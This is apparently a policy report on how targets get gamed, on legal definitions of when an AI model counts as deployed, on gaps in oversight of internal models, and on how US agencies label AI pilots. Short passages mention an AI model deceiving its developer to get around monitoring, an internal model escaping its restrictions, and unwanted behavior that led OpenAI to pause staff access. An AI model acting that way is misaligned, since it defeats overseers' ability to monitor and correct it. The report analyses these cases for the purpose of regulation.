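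People can also game a target by redefining its terms. Patients were supposed to get a hospital bed within 12 hours of an emergency admission, and some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. The eight-minute ambulance target covered only life-threatening emergencies, and services put anywhere from under 10% to over 50% of their emergency calls in that category. The spread shows how ambiguous the category was, but not how much of the variation was deliberate. A developer could similarly call a heavily modified model an "update" so that its rules for testing new models didn't apply.

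In job training, choosing the easy cases is called cream skimming. A center gets as much credit for a trainee who would have found work anyway as for one who found work because of the training. Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues (2011) conclude in *The Performance of Performance Standards* that skimming affected who got into the program, but so did the eligibility rules, people's own choices and whether they had heard of it. An AI developer could similarly test its model mostly on requests it already handles well.

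The worst documented harm in the English study occurred at a major hospital that met its waiting target for new eye patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and this is probably an underestimate. A developer that reports only on the risks named in its safety framework could likewise take staff away from risks the framework omits.

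These analogies are imperfect because overseers could compare hundreds of hospitals and training centers, which makes a pattern like a spike at eight minutes visible. A handful of AI companies releasing a few models each would produce too little data to reveal such a pattern. Developers also write many of their own targets, so they can sometimes change an inconvenient target instead of gaming it.

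### Remedies and what they cost

Using several measures makes it harder to satisfy them all by a trick. Campbell thought this would help, but people still gamed the star ratings, which had about 50. Extra measures help little if the same trick improves them all. The job-training program, for instance, also judged centers on cost per trainee employed. Since a center's budget was fixed, it could lower that figure only by reporting more people employed, which the main measure already rewarded. More measures also cost more to collect, and poor ones can make good work look bad. If only about 2% of a surgeon's patients die, a single extra death can turn a good year into an apparently bad one and discourage the surgeon from taking risky cases.

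Unannounced checks give people less chance to prepare. Bevan and Hood favor random visits along with regular audits of the data, partly because staff talk to inspectors. They cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors rarely left without a useful tip from an employee. But visits interrupt the work and require skilled inspectors with a right of entry.

Withholding part of the criteria is more controversial. Bevan and Hood compare it to speed cameras: drivers may know where the cameras are but not which ones are switched on. Their most extreme example is Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. A statistical method later applied to old records would have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood argue that if Shipman had known the method's threshold at the time, he would probably have kept the number of murders below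 it.

The obvious objection is that secret tests are unfair, because a manager shouldn't lose a job for missing a standard that nobody disclosed, and a company needs to know what the law requires before it releases a product. Bevan and Hood answer that a lottery can have public rules even though nobody knows the winning numbers in advance. An AI regulator could publish the standard and the method for choosing tests, but keep the questions secret until after the test, then release them so that the developer could contest the result. Developers would have fair notice of the standard, but the regulator would need new questions each time, and outsiders couldn't check them for mistakes beforehand.

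Weaker rewards reduce the motive to game a target. Koning and Heinrich (2013) note that some governments went back to paying contractors a fixed fee after performance contracts distorted their work. Holmstrom and Milgrom instead suggest putting the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another, and offering strong rewards only in the first. An AI company could, for example, reward its product staff for meeting launch dates but not the people who decide whether a model has passed its safety tests. But with weaker rewards, people may also try less hard at the things a target would have improved.

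### Did the targets work anyway?

The best reply to this school is that people can game a target and still improve. Nicholas Timmins, whose verdict LSE, Bevan's university, quotes in an account of the research, had "no doubt" that targets and terror worked, because managers concentrated on waiting times and those times fell. REF's *Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services* makes a similar case from the comparison between the four UK health services. (The REF is the exercise that grades British universities' research, so this is evidence for targets from a document written to meet one.)

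Patient surveys suggest that care did get faster, though by less than the hospitals reported. In 2002/03, 69% of patients surveyed said they had spent less than four hours in the emergency department, and in 2004/05, 77% said so. The official figure for the later year was 96%. Patients may misremember, but hospitals couldn't alter their answers. Strathern's sentence is therefore too strong for this case, because the waiting-time figures became less accurate without becoming worthless.

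It is harder to decide whether the improvement justified the harm. Faster treatment for very large numbers of people is a major benefit, but 25 people lost their sight at one hospital, and nobody looked systematically for similar harm elsewhere. Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the reported gain was genuine, but they wanted to repair the targets rather than abolish them, since the alternatives had problems too.

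The case for job-training targets is weaker. Barnow and Smith (2004), in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, found that most of the evidence showed that performance management systems encouraged cream skimming and strategic reporting and did not increase the average benefit of training.

One likely reason for the difference is that the waiting-time target was closer to what people wanted than the job-training target was. Patients want shorter waits for their own sake, so a hospital that really shortens them has done some good even if it neglects other things. Having a job on one particular day matters much less than earning more for years. Most AI safety tests resemble the job-training measure, because nobody wants a high refusal rate or a low score on a hacking test for its own sake. Gaming could therefore remove most of the value of such a test while its results kept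 improving.

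## When an AI model counts as deployed

A developer that promises to evaluate a model before deployment can keep the promise by testing sooner or by choosing a later event to count as deployment. It can count the model as deployed at internal deployment, when the first outside user gets access, or at general availability, when anyone can sign up. These dates can be weeks or months apart.

An AI developer is usually the first to use its own model, and may use it to help build the next one. A shipyard, by contrast, never uses a destroyer for its own work before handing it to the Navy. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have each had to decide when a model counts as deployed, and those in New York later changed their decision.

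### "Deploy" in California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a developer deploys such a model by making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Giving a third party the model "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" does not count as deployment.

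Deployment in California therefore starts with the first outside user, whether or not that user pays and whatever the developer calls the launch. The exclusion is sensible because developers could not otherwise have outsiders test a model before deploying it. Its weak point is the phrase "primary purpose", because the statute has no test for which purpose is primary when a user has more than one. For example, a bank that gets early access in return for feedback is both using the model and evaluating it.

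A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report can be part of a system card. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

Internal use triggers less visible duties, which apply only to those large developers. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that includes how the developer reviews risks and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The law doesn't define "extensively". Each developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The public can't request these summaries.

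New York's legislature started with a much broader definition. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, deploying meant "to use a frontier model" or to make it foreseeably available to others, so use by a developer's own staff counted. The act exempted training or developing the model, evaluating it or other frontier models, and complying with the law. An engineer who had model A grade model B's answers would have been evaluating, but one who had model A write the training code for model B would apparently have been deploying A. The act also imposed heavier duties than California did. A developer had to publish a safety protocol and put safeguards in place before deployment, and could not deploy a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths.

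New York has since replaced the broad definition. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed that January, copies California's definition of "deploy" and drops the ban on unreasonably risky deployment. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

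New York's amended law is still slightly stricter than California's about internal use. A developer needs the state's agreement to report less often than every three months. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York, so this duty can begin before anyone uses the model. But the statement covers the company's identity, offices, owners and contacts, and need not list any models.

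### Two European events

The EU AI Act uses two events where the American states use one. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, "placing on the market" means first supplying an AI system or a general-purpose model in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. A model is roughly the trained network, and a system is the product built around it. "Putting into service" applies only to systems, and it includes supplying one "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose".

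A developer that turns its own model into a coding assistant for its European staff has, on a plain reading of the Act, put a system into service. It is less clear whether the duties for models also apply, since those depend on placing the model on the market. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, cite recital 97, an explanatory passage under which a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. They conclude that the Act would cover most models that companies use internally for real work.

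The same recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A lawyer could argue either side of whether writing code for the company's next commercial model is "essential" to providing it. Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), on which Kwon and Casper rely for much of their reading, calls the Act's application to internal deployment an open question.

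The European Commission tried to clarify when a model counts as placed on the market in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines' examples include offering a model through an app, a website's chatbot or a programming interface, and some use for internal processes. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will follow them in enforcement, and it has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026.

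A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers of the riskiest models can comply. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before it reaches the market. But as Kwon and Casper note, developers have to submit the detailed report on a model's capabilities and test results only when they place the model on the market. If a model stays inside the company, regulators mostly see a general description of the company's safety process and reports of serious incidents.

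### Released to whom?

The United States has no federal law on when an AI model counts as deployed. An executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers would give the government early access for at most 30 days before they "release such models to other trusted partners". The order doesn't define "release".

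Taken literally, the 30 days end when the first partner gets access, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* summarizes the clause that way. Another law firm's summary, King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, describes the government's access as coming "before public release", as does CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The two readings differ by the length of the partner preview. "Up to 30 days" also sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer could give the government one day and still comply with the wording.

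The agencies may have defined "release" when they finalized the framework in August, but outsiders can't check. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still secret. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said it was still unclear even which models the framework covered. It does leave out open models, those with published weights, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), even though their release is the hardest to reverse.

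### One model on six dates

An invented model shows how much depends on the definition. Training ends on day 0. Staff start using the model on day 5, partners get a preview on day 30, and the developer completes its evaluation report on day 40. The public gets "experimental" access on day 50, and general availability follows on day 75. Suppose the developer is large, has staff and partners in California, New York and the EU, and did no earlier safety testing. (What the report would have to contain is a separate question.)

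| Definition | What starts deployment | Day | Evaluated before deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's original RAISE Act | Staff use the model for ordinary work | 5 | No, 35 days late |
| EU, putting into service | Staff in the EU use a system built on the model | 5 | No, 35 days late |
| EU, placing on the market, if internal use doesn't count | Partners in the EU get the model commercially | 30 | No, 10 days late |
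| California and New York as amended, if partners mainly use the model | Partner preview | 30 | No, 10 days late |
| California and New York as amended, if partners mainly evaluate it | "Experimental" public access | 50 | Yes, 10 days early |
| A rule based on general availability | General availability | 75 | Yes, 35 days early |

The same report is 35 days late under one definition of deployment and 35 days early under another. The developer's easiest way to make a late report count as on time is to describe its partners as evaluators. This moves the deployment date in California from day 30 to day 50 without changing what anyone does with the model.

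A "no" in the table isn't necessarily a violation. California requires a large developer to summarize the assessments that its own framework calls for. If the framework scheduled the main tests for day 40, the developer could publish a thin report on day 30 and arguably comply. The quarterly summaries of internal risk might not help either, because the 70 days between the first staff use and general availability can fit between two of them.

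Under the American order, the timing of government access also depends on what "release" means. If it means the partner preview, the 30 days can begin on day 0. If it means general availability, they begin no earlier than day 45, so the government would get access at least 15 days after the partners.

### What the laws miss inside the company

Kwon and Casper compared the EU, California and New York rules with a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, to see how each treats models that stay inside the company that developed them. They found three gaps, each present to some degree in all four frameworks.

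One problem is unclear scope, as when California leaves "extensively" undefined. The federal bill has a different problem. It would require developers of advanced systems to hand over code, training data and weights on request, but its ban on deploying without complying applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody. A company that kept its best model in-house could ignore the request without facing that ban.

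The rules also assume that a model stays the same between assessments. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February, retraining it on internal data and connecting it to new tools. By March it may be far more capable, though no single change looked important. California lets each large developer describe in its own framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new report. The EU Code's test is whether a change is "material", which the developer also judges.

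Finally, regulators may not know that an internal model exists. The public can see a released model, and users complain about it. An internal model produces no such signals, so even a regulator with the power to demand documents may not know what to ask for. New York will learn from its disclosure statements which companies to ask, but not which models to ask about. Nuclear regulators, by comparison, have inspectors on site.

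The paper lays out several remedies without recommending one. A law could impose duties based on how a company uses a model, such as relying on its work, giving it access to sensitive infrastructure, or running it with reduced safeguards. This targets the risk well, but a regulator would have to rely on the company's own account of that use. Alternatively, duties could begin once the company has used a set amount of computing to run the model. This threshold is easier to verify and harder to game, but the amount of computing can be a poor measure of risk, because a model may be more dangerous in an hour with permission to launch training runs than in a year of drafting emails.

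Other options are to require a new assessment when a model gains a dangerous capability or a high-stakes use, to make companies keep change logs that auditors can inspect, and to give regulators the underlying test data rather than summaries. Kwon and Casper add that none of this works without penalties, and that employees may be the only people able to report a violation. California protects some whistleblowers, but New York's act has no equivalent provision.

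The paper analyzes legal texts, so it shows how a model could escape oversight but not whether any company has used the gaps. A computing threshold still looks like the most practical replacement for "extensively", because company records would show the day a model crossed it. The threshold would need a second trigger to cover small but risky uses.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the word "experimental"

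Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on March 25, 2025, and labeled it "experimental". Within days people could use it for free. Google did not publish a model card (its name for a system card) until mid-April, about three weeks after the release. The model became generally available in June.

Critics accused Google of breaking its 2023 promise to the US government to publish safety reports on significant new public releases. Tulsee Doshi of the Gemini team responded in early April, telling TechCrunch that Google releases experimental models in a limited way to get feedback before the full launch. Doshi said that Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish its model card when the model became generally available.

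The reply makes sense if deployment means general availability, which came two months after the card. Under California's definition, which was not yet law, the model would have counted as deployed three weeks before the card came out. The label would not have changed that, because members of the public were using the model, and not mainly to evaluate it.

Two things weaken Google's defense. A release that anyone can use for free isn't limited in the way that matters for misuse. Google also wasn't consistently following the rule it cited, since Gemini 2.0 Flash, an earlier model, had been generally available since February without a card. But the late card doesn't show that the testing was late, and critics didn't identify any harm that an earlier card would have prevented.

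In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of violating the commitments it made at the 2024 summit in Seoul. One of the letter's requests was that Google count a model as deployed once the public can access it. Google answered that it was keeping its commitments. The two sides would have had much less to argue about if the commitments had specified which event counted as deployment.

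### Two limited releases in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a model called Mythos to a handful of partners, who could use it to find security flaws in software. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, later wrote that the company had "released" Mythos that month. The newsletter writer binarybreakaway called the same event a "non-release" in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*. Both descriptions are reasonable, because outside organizations had the model but the public did not. Under California's definition, Mythos was deployed if the partners got it mainly to check their own software, but not if they got it mainly to evaluate the model.

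OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a clearer test case. Its testing continued during its partner preview. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on June 26 but held back at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the model was "launching today in limited preview". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

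If the partners were using GPT-5.6 for their own work, it was deployed on June 26 under California law. OpenAI published a card that day, as the law requires, so its timing was better than Google's. But any test that ended during the preview ended after deployment. The limited release probably did reduce risk, since fewer people could misuse the model while OpenAI was still testing it. An accurate description would have been "tested before the preview, with more tests before general release".

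The preview also raises the question of who declares a release. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the voluntary framework amounts to licensing, because two weeks before the preview the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic's most advanced models off the market. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration now decides which companies get early access (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026), but a White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve companies' releases. If the government does control the release date, developers have less freedom to choose a convenient one, but the public is no better able to tell what the date means, because the criteria are secret.

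### The case for starting with the first outsider

Supporters of a narrow definition can point out that a company needs to know when a duty begins in order to comply with it. Outside access starts on a particular day, which the company can find in a contract or server log, but internal use can spread from one engineer to the whole company without any moment at which it becomes deployment.

Developers also need freedom to experiment, because they learn what a model can do by using it. They may train many versions that they never release. If each version needed a full public report before an engineer could try it on real code, the reports would take time from more useful safety work, and companies might stop trying the experimental versions that reveal problems. New York's original act exempted development and evaluation of the model itself, but engineers would have needed to know which of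 their daily tasks were exempt.

A public report on an internal model could also expose trade secrets by revealing to competitors what a company is working on months before launch. This is a stronger argument for confidential reporting than for no reporting, and both states already keep the internal-use summaries out of public records. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that developers may also redact their published frameworks to protect trade secrets and security. Confidential reports could still leak, and Kwon and Casper concede that a trusted system for handling such information would be hard to set up.

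A shared definition also has advantages. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that bringing the act closer to California's law may make it easier for companies to comply in several states. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* presents California's approach as a way to begin with transparency and gather evidence for later rules without halting the technology's development. On that view, it is better to start with a modest duty that companies meet than with an ambitious one that they spend years disputing.

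### The case for starting with the staff

The main argument for a broad definition is that some of the worst risks arise before a model is released to customers. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and they may let a model change code or start training runs. Kwon and Casper also warn that an unreleased model may be more valuable to thieves than any model on the market. California's lawmakers seem to have accepted this argument in principle. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", although the public report is due only at deployment.

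Internal use also affects people outside the company later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". If a faulty model helps build its successor, testing the successor on its release day may be too late to find out what went wrong.

Under California's definition, the unwanted behavior that led OpenAI to pause staff access to its long-running model happened before deployment. This gives limited support to a broad definition. Requiring evaluation before staff use probably wouldn't have prevented the behavior, because the company's evaluations at the time did not catch it. The episode is stronger evidence for monitoring internal use and reporting problems than for requiring a long series of tests before staff use a model.

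The two sides are easier to reconcile if the start of staff use and the start of outside use have separate names and duties. A confidential notice, access controls and monitoring could begin with staff use, and the public report could remain due when the first outsider gets the model for real work. OpenAI's Astra card already treats internal and external deployment separately, so the distinction is workable for at least one large developer. But a notice to the state would not satisfy people who think some models are too dangerous for even the developer's own staff to use. For them, the more important half of New York's original act was the ban on unreasonably risky deployment, which was later removed.

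### Counting incidents by phase

How early a model should count as deployed depends largely on when things go wrong, and there is little public information about that. A useful record would show when staff began using each model, how much they used it, what it could access and when its risk assessment was finished. It would also show whether each incident or near miss happened during internal use, partner preview or public access. A definition that ignored staff use would lose little if nearly all the serious ones happened after public release, but if many happened earlier, California's public report would come too late.

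Counting incidents wouldn't be enough to compare the risks of public and internal use, because the two groups may use the models in very different amounts. Suppose developers reported 30 incidents from public use and three from internal use. If staff accounted for only 1% of all use, their 9% share of the incidents would be about nine times what one would expect from their share of use. Severity matters too, since one stolen model could do more harm than many misused chatbots.

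Some of this information should become public soon. California's form for reporting critical safety incidents includes a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use, and the Office of Emergency Services must publish annual reports on the incidents beginning January 1, 2027. New York's reports begin a year later. But California's law requires only anonymized, aggregated information, so the state could publish totals without separating internal from external use.

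The reports will also leave out most near misses. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, lawmakers narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm. Loss of control of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. If an internal model escaped its restrictions and an engineer shut it down before anyone was hurt, the developer might have nothing to report. A low number of internal incidents in January would therefore be weak evidence that internal use is safe.

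The states could get much better evidence from the summaries that developers must already send them. They could ask developers to report near misses and a rough measure of internal use, then add up the figures across companies and publish the totals by phase. Because there are so few large developers, the states would have to make sure nobody could work out one company's figures from the totals.

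## How government agencies count the AI systems they use

Governments that use AI have to decide when a system counts as deployed, just as developers do. In US federal agencies, the label "deployed" or "pilot" can determine which safeguards a system needs, and the agencies mostly choose the label themselves.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, sets the rules. Its *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as memorandum M-25-21, requires safeguards for the riskiest uses of AI. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) tells agencies how to list their AI uses in public inventories. Intelligence agencies and the Defense Department don't have to publish these inventories. Defense officials said their department had 378 AI uses as of February 2026,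 according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

### Which systems need safeguards

Under M-25-21, AI is "high-impact" when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to housing or public benefits, and health and safety. A system can be high-impact even if a human makes the final decision. The memo presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects and diagnosing patients. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories isn't high-impact must explain why in writing, and the agency must publish a summary.

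Agencies must apply seven safeguards to high-impact AI. Before deploying a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. The agency must also monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer people an appeal "when appropriate" and take feedback from users and the public. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put all this in place, and had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply.

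An agency can lawfully keep using a high-impact system without all seven safeguards if it gets a waiver or runs the system as a pilot. To grant a waiver, the agency's chief AI officer must find in writing that a safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

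A pilot is exempt if it meets four conditions. It must be "of limited scale and duration", and the chief AI officer must certify it and keep a central record of the certification. People who may interact with the AI must be able to opt in and out "when possible", and the agency must still apply the safeguards "where practicable". The memo sets no maximum number of people or months. Agencies don't have to publish the certification, so a pilot leaves much less of a public record than a waiver.

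### Four stages and a missing question

The inventory instructions sort AI uses into four stages. A use is in pre-deployment while the agency is developing or acquiring it. A pilot "has been deployed in a limited test or pilot capacity". A deployed use is one that the agency has authorized or is using "to support the functions or mission of an agency". A retired use appeared in the previous year's inventory, but the agency has since stopped developing or using it.

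The definitions of "pilot" and "deployed" overlap. Border officers who try out a face-matching app on real travelers are running a limited test and also supporting their agency's mission, so the agency could label the app either way. The label matters because agencies have to answer the inventory's nine questions about risk only for high-impact uses that are "fully deployed."

| Label on a system in real use | Safeguards required after April 3, 2026 | Risk questions in the inventory |
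|---|---|---|
| Deployed, high-impact | All seven, unless waived | Required |
| Pilot, high-impact | "Where practicable", if the pilot meets the other conditions | Not required |
| Deployed, presumed high-impact but determined not | None of the seven | Not required |

A pilot that runs for years or covers a whole country may fail the condition on scale and duration, in which case the agency must apply all seven safeguards. But the inventory form has no field for whether a pilot meets the conditions, so readers can't tell whether it qualifies for the exemption.

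### The 2025 inventory

OMB's consolidated inventory for 2025 has 3,611 entries. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally built from OMB's file, counts 1,040 deployed uses, 440 pilots, 1,479 uses in pre-deployment and 314 retired ones. The remaining 338 have no recorded stage. Fewer than a third of the entries are listed as fully deployed, though the total could easily be mistaken for the number of AI systems the government is using.

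The growth rate is just as easy to misread. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the increase over 2024 at 105%, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) put it at 69%, because they started from different totals for 2024. Some of the growth is only a change in reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425, mainly because the agency had begun to include research and development, a spokesperson told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

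Agencies labeled 445 uses high-impact, about 12% of the total. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accounts for 215 of them. The Department of Health and Human Services has the longest list, with 447 uses, but calls only two of them high-impact. Agencies classified another 110 uses as "presumed high-impact but determined not".

Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies first published these inventories in January, before the safeguards were due in April, so a blank answer doesn't show that an agency missed the deadline. AI Analytics also reports that only 16 of the 445 high-impact uses had an established appeal process, but that figure is less informative because the 445 include pilots and unfinished systems that didn't have to answer.

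Waivers are rare, though OMB's inventory doesn't include a total. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around the April deadline and found that the Department of Energy was one of the few using a waiver (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The waiver excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so the tool apparently didn't need a waiver.

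### What changed around the deadline

Several agencies relabeled some of their AI uses. The VA answered the risk questions for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others from deployed to pre-deployment or retired, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. If the VA really stopped using those four, it did what the memo requires. The Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which seems reasonable if staff use it for ordinary office work.

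The change that looks most like avoidance came from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). DHS had listed an ICE tool that captures and analyzes license plates as operational since September 2025. Early in 2026, MeriTalk reported that the tool's impact assessment and independent evaluation were unfinished and that it had no fail-safe yet. DHS missed the April deadline for updating its inventory and published the update in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the two versions and found that ICE had moved the tool back to "pilot" and deleted its answers about safeguards without giving a reason.

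If the safeguards were still unfinished in April, ICE would have had to stop using the tool as a deployed system but could have kept using it as a certified pilot. ICE may have relabeled it for that reason. It may also have cut the tool back to a real trial, or corrected a label that had been wrong from the start. The inventory doesn't list how many officers use the tool or how many plates it scans, so an outsider can't tell which explanation is right. DHS did not respond to FedScoop before publication.

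Some other entries seem to have outdated labels. ICE listed a high-impact translation tool as in pre-deployment in January, but the July version says it went into use in June 2025. The Coast Guard listed a tool for spotting people in the water as a pilot, but FedScoop reported that it had been operational since September 2024. That label may also be wrong, but the form uses the same date field for operational systems and pilots, so September 2024 may only be when the pilot began.

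An agency can also change which safeguards apply to a system by changing its impact label. Customs and Border Protection decided that its app for verifying travelers' identities was not high-impact after all. It erased its earlier answers about safeguards and published no justification in the inventory, although the memo calls for a public summary of each such decision.

### GAO's audits

GAO has been checking these inventories since they were new. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covered 23 agencies. Twenty reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses, and three reported none. Only five of the 20 gave comprehensive information about every use, according to FedScoop.

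In a 2025 report on generative AI, GAO reviewed the 2023 and 2024 AI inventories of 11 agencies. It chose agencies that had publicly reported using generative AI, so the sample was not designed to find agencies that used it without reporting it.

The most detailed audit is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which examined the Internal Revenue Service's (IRS) internal inventory from June 2025. The inventory listed 126 active uses of AI. The auditors checked whether required fields were complete and dates were consistent, and they read documents and interviewed officials to look for missing systems. They found three kinds of problems, each of which needs a different remedy.

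In June 2025, GAO reported that the inventory left out the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities. IRS officials said they had not known that the contractor was using AI. The criminal investigation unit had also left out several tools that gather online information to build cases, partly because its officials found the earlier OMB instructions unclear. They planned to add seven. Other systems could also be missing, because the IRS had not checked thousands of contracting documents for AI. Better labels in the inventory would not fix these omissions.

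Other entries were incomplete or wrong, and GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 of them. Over a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly 10% lacked a status (such as active or paused) or a stage of development. The IRS had suspended its quality reviews in early 2025 after losing staff. Its officials said they preferred a partial entry to none, which is sensible as long as someone completes it later.

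GAO and the IRS also disagreed about what counts as one use. The IRS had built a tool to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units now use it to choose returns to audit based on the risk of noncompliance. The IRS listed these as one use because the goals were similar. GAO wanted separate entries, so that the IRS would record when each use began and decide separately whether each was high-impact. They had the same dispute about a program that translates computer code and a chatbot that answers questions about code. OMB would have to define "use case" more exactly to settle these disputes, because neither side had the facts wrong and more careful record-keeping would not help.

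The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, and its February 2026 policy clarified the rules for contractors' AI and for sensitive uses such as law enforcement.

Audits of two other agencies show that the quality of reporting varies widely. The Small Business Administration published no inventories for 2021 through 2024, and its first, in March 2026, listed seven uses (MeriTalk, 2026). By contrast, GAO found in February 2026 that DHS's January inventory contained the required information (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*, 2026). But a complete entry can still reveal little. For Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app that ICE officers use, DHS wrote that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" but gave no monitoring results. An earlier audit by the department's inspector general found that DHS had kept 66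 uses out of its public inventory without formally justifying the exclusions.

The government-wide dispute over definitions is about the phrase "principal basis". The Biden administration's rules had covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had considered risky in 2024, they classified 175 as high-impact under the new rules and 32 as not high-impact, including nine that the Justice Department uses in law enforcement. For more than half of the 32, agencies explained that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, told FedScoop that it is much easier to determine whether AI is part of a decision at all. That test would be clearer, but it would also cover many minor tools.

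No audit has shown that an agency called a system a pilot to avoid safeguards. But GAO has mostly checked whether inventory entries exist and are complete, rather than whether a listed pilot is really a limited trial.

### Why pilots might deserve lighter rules

OMB wants safeguards to be "proportionate to the anticipated risk", and a small trial usually puts fewer people at risk than a national program. A trial can also supply the evidence the safeguards require. For an impact assessment, an agency has to compare the AI with the existing process and estimate costs and savings, which it may not know until its staff have tried the system.

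Heavy requirements might also stop useful projects before they start. Federal technologists who had successfully expanded pilots told Brookings it was important to have a supervisor who explicitly gave them room to experiment. Brookings also notes that AI is changing so fast that a pilot may be obsolete before the agency can expand it. If every trial first needed an appeals process and a full assessment, agencies might keep using older tools that work worse.

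California's law on AI developers similarly doesn't count outside testers' access to a model as deployment. But those testers know they are testing a model, whereas a driver whose license plate ICE scans probably doesn't know about the pilot and can't opt out. A faulty system can harm fewer people in a small pilot, but each harm, such as a wrongful arrest, can be just as serious. The argument for lighter rules is therefore strong for a tool that drafts letters and much weaker for one that identifies suspects.

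### What the inventory would need to record

The inventory would need to record each pilot's size and length before it could show whether agencies use pilots to avoid safeguards. It would need separate fields for the start date, the planned end date, any extensions, the number of staff using the system and the number of people it affects. It should also record whether officials act on the system's output or only compare it with decisions they make in the usual way.

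Agencies would also have to give the date of the chief AI officer's certification, say whether people can opt out, list the safeguards they left out, and explain why those weren't practicable. M-25-21 already requires agencies to track the certifications centrally, so some of this information should exist. Agencies could give sensitive figures to OMB and auditors without publishing them.

Each system needs a permanent identifier and a dated history of its labels, with a reason for every change. OMB asks for identifiers, but Brookings found that some agencies' entries lack them, which makes it hard to track a system from year to year.

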